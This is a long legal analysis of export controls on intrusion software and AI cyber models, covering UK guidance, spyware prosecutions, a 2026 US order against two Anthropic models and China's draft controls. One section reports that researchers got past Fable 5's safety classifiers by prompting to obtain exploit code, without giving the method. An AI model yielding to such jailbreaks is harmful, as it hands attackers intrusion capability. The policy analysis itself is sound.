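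Britain can also control items that are not on the list. In 2022 it widened its military end-use rules to cover police forces, security services and intelligence agencies in embargoed destinations, and anyone doing research or procurement for them. It also added China to those destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had already used the wider rules on surveillance technology. The ECJU could therefore require a licence for an exploit going to a Chinese police contractor even if it accepted that exploits are unlisted. The University of Cambridge's *Guidance for technology and software controls* (2025) warns researchers that such an export is also likely to be controlled if they know the recipient intends to use it for military purposes in an embargoed country.

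### The 2015 British guidance

In August 2015 the ECJU's predecessor, the Export Control Organisation, published guidance on the intrusion software entries. According to Bromley and Brockmann's guide, this guidance was still the only national document devoted to them more than ten years later. It is not legally binding and predates the 2017 exemptions.

iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reported its contents along with objections from Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security start-up. The guidance exempted mass-market software, which the American proposal of that year did not. By Cross's reading, it controlled other penetration testing tools, even when a company sent them to its own offices abroad. It also controlled research that explained how to defeat a protective countermeasure and run outside instructions.

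Under a concession for harmless demonstrations, a description was unlikely to be controlled if its only outcome was to launch a calculator. Cross objected that doing so means running externally provided instructions, and the definition of intrusion software supports him. The concession was still useful to researchers, who could follow this established custom and cite an official document if anyone complained.

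The Export Control Organisation aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99 per cent within 60. Cross thought this far too slow for people warning software makers about flaws. The 2017 exemption has since lifted the control on explanations sent for that purpose, but a researcher who wants to send an unpublished 4D004 tool to a country outside the general licences still has to wait for a decision.

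### Whether a government department needs a licence

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so when it sends something abroad, the exporter is the British government. The official guidance *UK strategic export controls* (2023) describes the controls as applying to "anyone" who exports or transfers controlled software or technology, which, read literally, includes a government department.

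There is, however, a good argument that the institute can send a controlled tool abroad without a licence. Under a long-standing rule of British constitutional law, an Act of Parliament binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. If the Export Control Act does neither, it does not bind the institute. That would make some practical sense, since one part of the government would otherwise have to ask another for permission and could be prosecuted for not asking.

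How the rule applies to the institute does not seem to be publicly settled. The government could easily settle this by publishing its view or by giving the institute a licence as a precaution. In any case, a private contractor could not assume that it shares the Crown's position when it sends its own files abroad. British immunity also would not affect American controls if the institute wanted to forward US-origin items to another country.

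### HackingTeam and FinFisher

The two best-known European enforcement cases concern companies that sold spyware to governments. In one, the authority withdrew a licence, and in the other, prosecutors brought criminal charges.

HackingTeam, based in Milan, held a global licence that let it export its spyware to many countries without a separate application for each sale. Italy's Ministry of Economic Development revoked the licence in spring 2016. The previous summer, an intruder had published many of the company's internal files, including records of sales to governments with poor human rights records. HackingTeam then needed an individual licence for each sale outside the EU, but it could still sell within the EU without one because the control entries for intrusion software are not in Annex IV of the EU dual-use regulation. The company stayed in business and later became Memento Labs.

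The German case concerns FinFisher's sales to Turkey. In summer 2017, FinSpy appeared on a fake copy of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for anti-government demonstrators. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint in Munich in July 2019. Investigators searched 15 premises in Germany and Romania in October 2020. Prosecutors also seized the companies' accounts, and FinFisher ceased business and filed for insolvency in March 2022.

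ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged four former FinFisher executives on 3 May 2023 with intentionally violating the licensing requirements for dual-use goods. They allege that FinFisher signed a contract worth €5.04 million in January 2015, weeks after the intrusion software entries took effect in the EU. Bloomberg's *Four Accused of Violating German Law in Turkish Spyware Deal* (2023) identifies the customer as Turkey's National Intelligence Organization. The contract included software, hardware, technical support and training. According to the prosecutors, the executives put the export paperwork through a company in Bulgaria to make it appear that FinFisher no longer served customers outside the EU from Munich, while they continued to run the whole business there.

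The executives charged in Munich had apparently not been sent to prison by February 2026. That month a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of the spyware company Intellexa, and three others. Dilian said he would appeal. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) quotes John Scott-Railton of the research group Citizen Lab describing the Greek case as the first time a spyware executive had been convicted and sentenced to prison. The Munich case could still have ended in a fine or an acquittal, but ECCHR's own history of it records nothing after the charges.

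The Greek court also relied on laws other than export control. To Vima reports that the offences involved illegal interference with personal data systems and breaches of the secrecy of communications. As in the Williams case in the United States, prosecutors won a conviction without having to prove that an item was on a control list.

A government can revoke a licence much more easily than it can prove a crime, but revocation works only on companies that have applied for a licence. More than eight years passed between the Turkish contract and the FinFisher charges, though the seizure of the company's accounts during the investigation put it out of business before any trial.

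### Action against researchers

No European authority is publicly known to have prosecuted or fined a researcher for sharing an exploit. This is somewhat reassuring, especially given the Council's statement that researchers are not the target. But authorities may have intervened without it becoming public, since most states publish little about individual licensing decisions and a researcher who received an informal warning might not want to publicise it.

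Some researchers have withheld details without any official action. iTnews reported that in July 2015 a British researcher left the details of his exploits out of an academic paper because he feared that including them would break the Wassenaar rules. The exemption for disclosure did not exist yet, and it might not have helped him anyway, because he was writing for other researchers and not for the people responsible for fixing the flaws.

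## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

The intrusion software entries cover tools and know-how but don't mention AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

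The dispute was about whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model that stays on American servers. If it does, an American company may need a licence to let a British evaluator prompt its model, even if nobody sends her a file.

### The release and the jailbreak

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like harmful cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

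A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards through prompting. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. About a day later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

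### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The government didn't publish it, but Bloomberg saw a copy. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". In it, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions.

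The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, covered every foreign customer.

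In these regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation from outside the United States. The letter therefore applied to a German user in Berlin and to a German engineer at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. It didn't cover American users, but they also lost access in the shutdown. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

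### Two accounts of the risk

The Commerce Department did not publicly explain its decision at the time. The fullest account of the government's side came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic gave its side in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in the later post on redeployment.

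| | Government side | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | Several minor flaws and code showing how to exploit one of them |
| What happened before the letter | Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| How Fable 5 compared with other models | No comparison published | Weaker models could do the same things |
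| Why the government acted | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | A misunderstanding |

To support its account, Anthropic reported tests showing that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The eight models it named included its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little capability away from attackers, at least for the reported flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter opposing the restrictions, which they said hindered finding and patching flaws.

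However, Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and its first statement mentioned only the discovery of known flaws, not the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's tests covered only the cases in Amazon's report, so they don't rule out the same technique working on something more dangerous. Rasser says it is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claims.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards to get around. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeats a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. That would be a much better reason for restricting the model, but the report relied on one anonymous source.

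### The partial release and the lifting

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

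The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, without a licence, but Anthropic still needed a licence to let her use Fable 5. Fable 5 was for the public and Mythos 5 was for a vetted list, so the government presumably cared more about the size of the audience than about the safeguards.

The department fully lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI, the US testing institute, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were very strong.

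The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the lifting followed a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

- give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response
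- set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government testing
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Neither side has said whether these were formal conditions. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. The commitments have force even if they aren't legally binding, because the department could send another letter as quickly as it sent the first.

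Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations even after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones.

### Testing institutes and foreign staff

The order cut off everyone, including foreign testing institutes. Britain's AISI had tested both models before their release, and TechSpot reported that the shutdown locked the institute out of systems it was still evaluating. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister confirming in the House of Lords on 16 June that both models were unavailable worldwide, but she did not confirm TechSpot's report about the institute.

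The letter covered every foreign destination, and the published accounts of it mention no exception for allied governments or safety testing, so AISI would have needed an exemption even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order treated Britain far more strictly than the cyber entries do, since they usually let an American company send even an exploit generator to London without a licence.

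Foreign staff of American evaluators were in the same position. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that the ban extended to foreign employees of US companies and to cyber defenders from partner countries. If Anthropic had restored access for Americans only, an evaluator in California could have kept testing with its American staff but not with British staff in the same office. The letter of 26 June solved this for organisations listed in the annex, but other evaluators had to wait until the ban was lifted.

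The British institute still had trouble getting access to American models after the order ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI the next version for testing before its launch on 1 September, though similar American organisations had access. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited press reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The June licence requirement no longer existed, so it can't have been the legal reason for either refusal, but the institute's access still depended on the willingness of Anthropic and the US government.

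### The two provisions behind the order

Commerce cited two legal provisions in the June letter, and neither has anything to do with the intrusion software entries.

One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

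Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The order's scope is harder to justify. The risk that Chinese intelligence will use a model is a good reason to require a licence for China, and perhaps for customers who might be fronts for it, but it is less clear why a hospital in Leeds should need one. The department could have argued that users can disguise their location, which would make a ban limited to a few countries easy to evade, but the letter as reported contained no such explanation.

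On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces the letter.

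Using these provisions gave the department a great deal of freedom. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure takes know-how out of the intrusion software entries, but it doesn't override a separate licence requirement in an is-informed letter. Anthropic also couldn't have relied on License Exception ACE to keep serving a private security company in France, because ACE covers only the listed cybersecurity items. An exporter can therefore classify a tool correctly, confirm that it qualifies for ACE, and still get a letter requiring a licence.

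The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was so widely available. This seems doubtful, because software counts as published only if people can pass it on without restriction, and Fable 5's users never received a copy to pass on.

### Whether remote access is an export

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that emails its weights to Paris has exported them, and letting a foreign employee in San Francisco handle them is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, though he warns that restricting foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

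Ordinary users send prompts over the internet and receive answers without ever handling the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this doesn't reveal the model's weights, design or source code, so it isn't a "release" of the model. If there is no release, the department had no power over foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers only releases.

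BIS's own advisory opinions support this view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. For example, an American company does not export its spreadsheet program when a French accountant uses it through her browser. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and the cloud computing industry has relied on them for years.

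The essay predicts that the department will respond by citing "distillation", in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. On this argument, a determined user with unrestricted access can extract so much of a model's ability that granting the access amounts to handing over the model.

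The paper responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the paper argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't be enough to trigger the rule.

The comparison is useful but applies less widely than they suggest. Emailing object code to another country is an export, so the exclusion has little bearing on users abroad, who were most of the people the order affected. For those users, a better reply is that distillation produces a new model that imitates the old one, without moving the original weights.

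The department can make its best case without relying on distillation. Explaining to someone in Shanghai by phone how to defeat a browser's protections may already be an export of technology. It would be odd to require a license for that call but not for a model that can give the same explanation, answer follow-up questions and write the code for thousands of people at once. Rozenshtein adds that the department could defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

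This is a good argument for giving the government such a power, but a weaker argument that the government already had it. A spreadsheet rarely produces controlled know-how, so the old opinions may not settle how the rules apply to a model that does. But most of what Fable 5 produced was ordinary text and code unrelated to any controlled item. Treating all of it as an export because a little might be dangerous greatly stretches the meaning of "export".

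### Model outputs as controlled technology

The department would have had a stronger case under a narrower theory, set out by Rozenshtein, that some of a model's individual answers are themselves controlled technology. Technology under the EAR can include information necessary to develop software for cyber attacks, and the definition does not require a human to have written it. If a foreign user gets instructions from a model for developing a controlled tool, the answer could be an export even though the model never moved.

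The Harvard Law Review essay concedes that this theory avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it objects that the theory doesn't fit the June letter. Lutnick restricted two named models, not particular answers, and the letter didn't identify which controlled items the answers might help somebody make. The essay also argues that answers a model hasn't yet given are at most "potential access" to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

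These are good objections to the order, but they don't refute the theory itself. Once a model has given a detailed answer, access to that answer is actual rather than potential.

However, Amazon's report fits the theory badly. Fable 5 had found some flaws and written code to exploit one of them, and BIS reads the cyber entries as controlling neither the flaws nor the code. An explanation of how to build the exploit might have been controlled, but neither side has said that Fable 5 gave one. The output that alarmed the government may therefore have been legal for an American researcher to email to France without a licence.

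Evidence that models produce controlled information mainly concerns arms rather than intrusion software. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers for information about weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department controls under separate arms regulations. An expert who had done this kind of classification work for the State Department helped assess the answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category.

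The testers asked plain questions and didn't try any jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably have got more. But they didn't build any of the items to check whether the answers were right, and outsiders can't check the results because the testers kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules. The tests also didn't cover exploits. They make it plausible that a model can explain how to develop intrusion software in enough detail for export controls to apply to the explanation, but they don't show how often that happens.

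A developer can't assume that its model's answers are exempt as published information. An answer that repeats a public web page is probably exempt, but a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. The institute argues that sending an answer to one user doesn't publish it, even if anyone can use the model. This matters for exploits because a model that has just found a new flaw can't be repeating published instructions for exploiting it.

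### Who exports an answer

Suppose an evaluator in London asks an American model how to take over a particular browser, and the answer is controlled technology. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending. The Law Reform Institute concludes that this should be the company that developed and deployed the model. That company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, while the evaluator who typed the prompt is only the recipient.

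The company may be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering, because civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent. The institute limits its conclusion to closed models, where one company usually controls both the model and access to it. It doesn't settle what happens if somebody downloads an open model and runs it on their own machine.

This is the most sensible reading of the current rules, though neither BIS nor the State Department had confirmed it when the institute wrote. It is also hard to comply with, because an expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled. The result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and a model doesn't have reliable information about either. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would make the model much less useful for ordinary engineering.

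Cyber evaluations are easier in one respect, because the company knows who the evaluator is and can work out the licensing position before giving access. But they also raise a problem, because evaluators often ask the company to switch off the safeguards. A company that does this for a foreign institute should expect the model to produce detailed attack know-how.

Developers have the same problem inside their own offices. A foreign engineer who tests an unreleased model in San Francisco may receive export-controlled information, which would be a deemed export. The institute recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, a developer would log what staff ask internal models, screen the staff who have access and train them in export rules.

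### The lawsuit, the bill and the end of the weights control

A court could have settled some of this. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington to have the order set aside. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under every statute the department might rely on, and it invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

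Legion's argument under the Berman Amendment was weaker. The amendment protects "informational materials" such as books and films from restrictions under the president's emergency economic powers, but Commerce had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so the government never had to defend its position before a judge.

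Congress has not settled the question either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR, but the bill was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs this extra authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

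The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meanwhile abandoned the one list entry written for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025 to cover model weights, but not the use of a model over the internet. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but the regulations implementing it remained until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded them on 19 November 2026.

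The same November rule restricts remote access to computing power differently from the June letter. It mainly requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Because the requirement applies to the chips, which cross borders, BIS didn't have to argue that using a computer from abroad is itself an export.

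After the repeal, a laboratory that sends unpublished model weights from California to London is still exporting them under US law. Without 4E091, the weights would normally be classified as EAR99, and the laboratory would need a licence only because of the recipient, the intended use or a letter like the one Anthropic received.

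## China's October 2026 draft on AI-driven malicious code and vulnerability discovery

China has never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI hacking technology. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. Exporters of either had to start registering with the government on the day the draft came out.

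Chinese officials had been discussing controls on AI since at least July, when Reuters reported that they were meeting AI companies. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the possible controls covered both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It also rates GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that officials talked about limiting foreign downloads of model weights while letting foreign customers use the models as a service.

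### The draft and the catalogue

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2025 version of the catalogue and explains that it has two parts. Technologies in the prohibited part may not leave China under any circumstances. Those in the restricted part may leave subject to a review under other Chinese laws.

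The catalogue is separate from China's two dual-use lists. MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), the full reissued catalogue, refers dual-use technology to the export control system, so a Chinese company that doesn't find its hacking tool in the catalogue still has to check the dual-use lists.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The 2023 revision took about a year from draft to adoption, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun. The ministries narrowed or clarified some of that revision's new entries after hearing from industry, so the final wording of the cyber items could also differ from the draft. The 2023 catalogue took effect on the day it was published, so a laboratory has good reason to check for a new version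 immediately before it sends anything.

### The two cyber items

Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) gives the English name of the item on the prohibited list as "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology". "Mutation" presumably means rewriting a malicious program so that it looks different but does the same thing, which helps it get past antivirus software that recognises the old version.

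In answers published by Xinhua as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson describes the item on the restricted list as AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology. "Assisted" sounds broader than "driven" and could cover a tool that only suggests where a human researcher should look.

It's less clear how independent the AI has to be for the ban to apply. The spokesperson first called the prohibited technology "AI-driven" but later justified controlling it by describing AI that generates malicious code autonomously. A program that writes malware by itself would meet both descriptions, but a coding assistant that helps a human write it might meet only the first.

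An annex to the announcement sets out the technical scope of each item. The spokesperson said that most of the 40 entries have specific technical thresholds, such as a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year for polysilicon production lines. For large AI models, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports a threshold of 2 trillion parameters or, alternatively, certain world-leading capabilities. Neither the announcement's main text nor the spokesperson's answers give a threshold for the two cyber items, so a laboratory can't tell from the items' names alone whether a weak flaw-finding tool is exempt.

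### The registration duty

The draft catalogue has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, but the registration duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty applies to exports of the technologies in the annex, including exports already under way when it began.

An exporter must register before any of the following:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property
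- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- any other export for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration, by a notice or similar means.

The last of these gives the ministry a power somewhat like an American "is-informed" letter, but much milder, because it creates a duty to register rather than a licence requirement.

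The exporter gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use, and the expected value of the export. The request for a value suggests the ministries were thinking mainly of commercial deals, but the announcement does not exempt technology that a laboratory gives away. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, although they can ask the ministries for help.

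The announcement doesn't include an approval step. The draft would ban exports of AI malware technology outright, but until the new catalogue takes effect, a company could apparently register such an export and go ahead with it, unless another law prevented this. Few companies are likely to try, because they would have to tell the government who was selling the technology and to whom.

### Open source, joint research and remote access

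The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. For some other exports, the ministries propose automatic licences and similar conveniences. The spokesperson said this would basically let exporters send the technology as soon as they had reported it.

The published explanation leads to these results for restricted AI technology:

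| How foreigners get the technology or use it | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already open source or in a published paper | Not controlled |
| The owner now releases it as open source | Automatic licence or similar |
| Joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence or similar |
| Work on international standards | Automatic licence or similar |
| The company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
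| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Foreigners use a restricted large model through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |

(An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a foreign company can use a model without having a copy of it.)

The second row differs from American law, under which publishing a program exempts it from the regulations. In China, releasing restricted technology as open source would itself count as an export, though the government expects to approve such releases quickly. This is still much less strict than the download limits officials discussed in July.

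The automatic licences presumably don't cover the prohibited item, because a ban would have little effect if exporters could get a licence automatically. A laboratory could then open-source a new tool for finding flaws but not one for writing malware.

The exemption for public technology also limits what the draft can achieve. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported within a week of the announcement that the weights of Z.ai's newer model were publicly available. The catalogue won't stop anyone who has downloaded a capable open model from building a flaw-finding tool around it outside China.

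### Differences from the Wassenaar entries

The Chinese draft prohibits the export of technology for generating malicious code but, on the most natural reading, not the code itself, just as the Wassenaar entries leave out intrusion software itself. Finished malware could therefore fall outside the new entry, even though the system that wrote it could not be exported.

However, the two sets of controls cover different tools. A program that generates exploits without AI can fall under 4D004 but not under the Chinese item. An AI system that writes crude file-deleting programs, which don't evade antivirus software or defeat a computer's protections, could fall under the Chinese item but probably not under 4D004. An exploit that opens the calculator meets the definition of intrusion software, but it's debatable whether it is malicious.

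The restricted item goes further than anything in the Wassenaar text, which generally leaves out tools that only look for flaws. China would require a licence for some of these tools even if the exporter only wanted to help foreigners fix their software. *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian security press, points out that such tools help defenders find errors but can also help someone prepare an attack. The same is true of the ordinary vulnerability scanners that companies sell worldwide.

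China's published list of conveniences omits vulnerability disclosure and incident response, which the Wassenaar states exempted in 2017. The list isn't exhaustive, so the ministries could add them. The omission matters little to a researcher who only wants to report a flaw, because the draft targets the technology for finding flaws. It matters more if the software's maker asks how the AI found the flaw, so that its engineers can look for similar ones. Under the Wassenaar text, the researcher could explain this freely as part of fixing the flaw, whereas a Chinese researcher might need a licence.

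China's position on remote access is clearer than the American one. The spokesperson said that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to somewhere outside it, and that using a restricted large model through an API doesn't count. This is close to BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud software and almost the opposite of the June order against Anthropic. Under that test, showing restricted technology to a foreign colleague in Beijing doesn't seem to be an export, whereas American law could treat doing the same in San Francisco as one.

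But the spokesperson's answer was about restricted large models, and it doesn't expressly cover an online service that finds flaws or any service based on the prohibited technology. A flaw-finding service that stays on a server in Shanghai should pass the test of whether technology has moved. It would be unwise to rely on the answer for a service that writes malware.

### The ministry's reasons and other readings

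The spokesperson justified the controls on security grounds, saying that technology such as autonomous malware generation could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and could endanger both China and other countries if non-state groups or malicious organisations obtained it. The spokesperson also said the revision was routine, followed international practice and wasn't aimed at any country.

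Analysts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) agreed that the draft was routine and said it wouldn't impede international exchange. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so this isn't independent support. The analysts are right that companies can still lawfully export restricted technologies, but this doesn't apply to the 14 technologies on the prohibited list.

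Analysts outside China put more emphasis on rivalry between states. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could be seen as a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, saw it as part of a wider fragmentation in trade and access to technology. Neither was talking about the cyber items in particular. Their readings fit the proposed controls on chip design and solar panels better than they fit a ban on exporting malware generators, which a government could want even if it had no rivals.

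*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief published by the Washington think tank FDD three months before the draft, describes a conflict between China's open-source strategy, which depends on spreading its models widely, and the dangers of the more advanced models. This conflict helps explain the draft's design, which looks like a compromise, with quick permission for open-source releases and an export ban on a few technologies that officials consider too dangerous.

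The worry about misuse, mainly by criminals and other non-state groups, is believable but doesn't fully explain the ban's scope. The ban would also stop exports to friendly governments and to foreign companies that test their own defences, and the catalogue doesn't restrict the use of the same technology inside China.

### A Chinese laboratory in an international test

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai joins a cyber evaluation with the British and American testing institutes, which ask for its agent harness and findings.

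If the laboratory designed the harness to help a model find flaws, the harness may be AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology. While the interim rules apply, the laboratory should register before it lets the institutes use the harness abroad. Once the draft is in force, the laboratory would need a licence. It could ask for an automatic one on the grounds that the test is joint research, but officials might object that comparing models isn't joint development.

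A harness that also turns flaws into working exploits is riskier to send. If officials regard the exploits as malicious code, the harness is on the prohibited list and the laboratory can't get a licence. It could reasonably argue that exploits written for a test aren't malicious, but it would have to convince the government that wrote the ban. The laboratory might do better to remove the exploit-writing part, or to run the tests itself in Shanghai and send only the scores.

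The two cyber items are less likely to cover a general-purpose harness that contains nothing specific to hacking, but the laboratory would still have to check the draft's other entries on AI agents.

Findings are easier to send abroad under the draft, because a report of a flaw is a result of the discovery technology, not the technology itself. The spokesperson also said that the catalogue doesn't cover products made with controlled technology. That statement was probably about manufactured goods such as solar panels, so it may not apply to an exploit that an AI has written.

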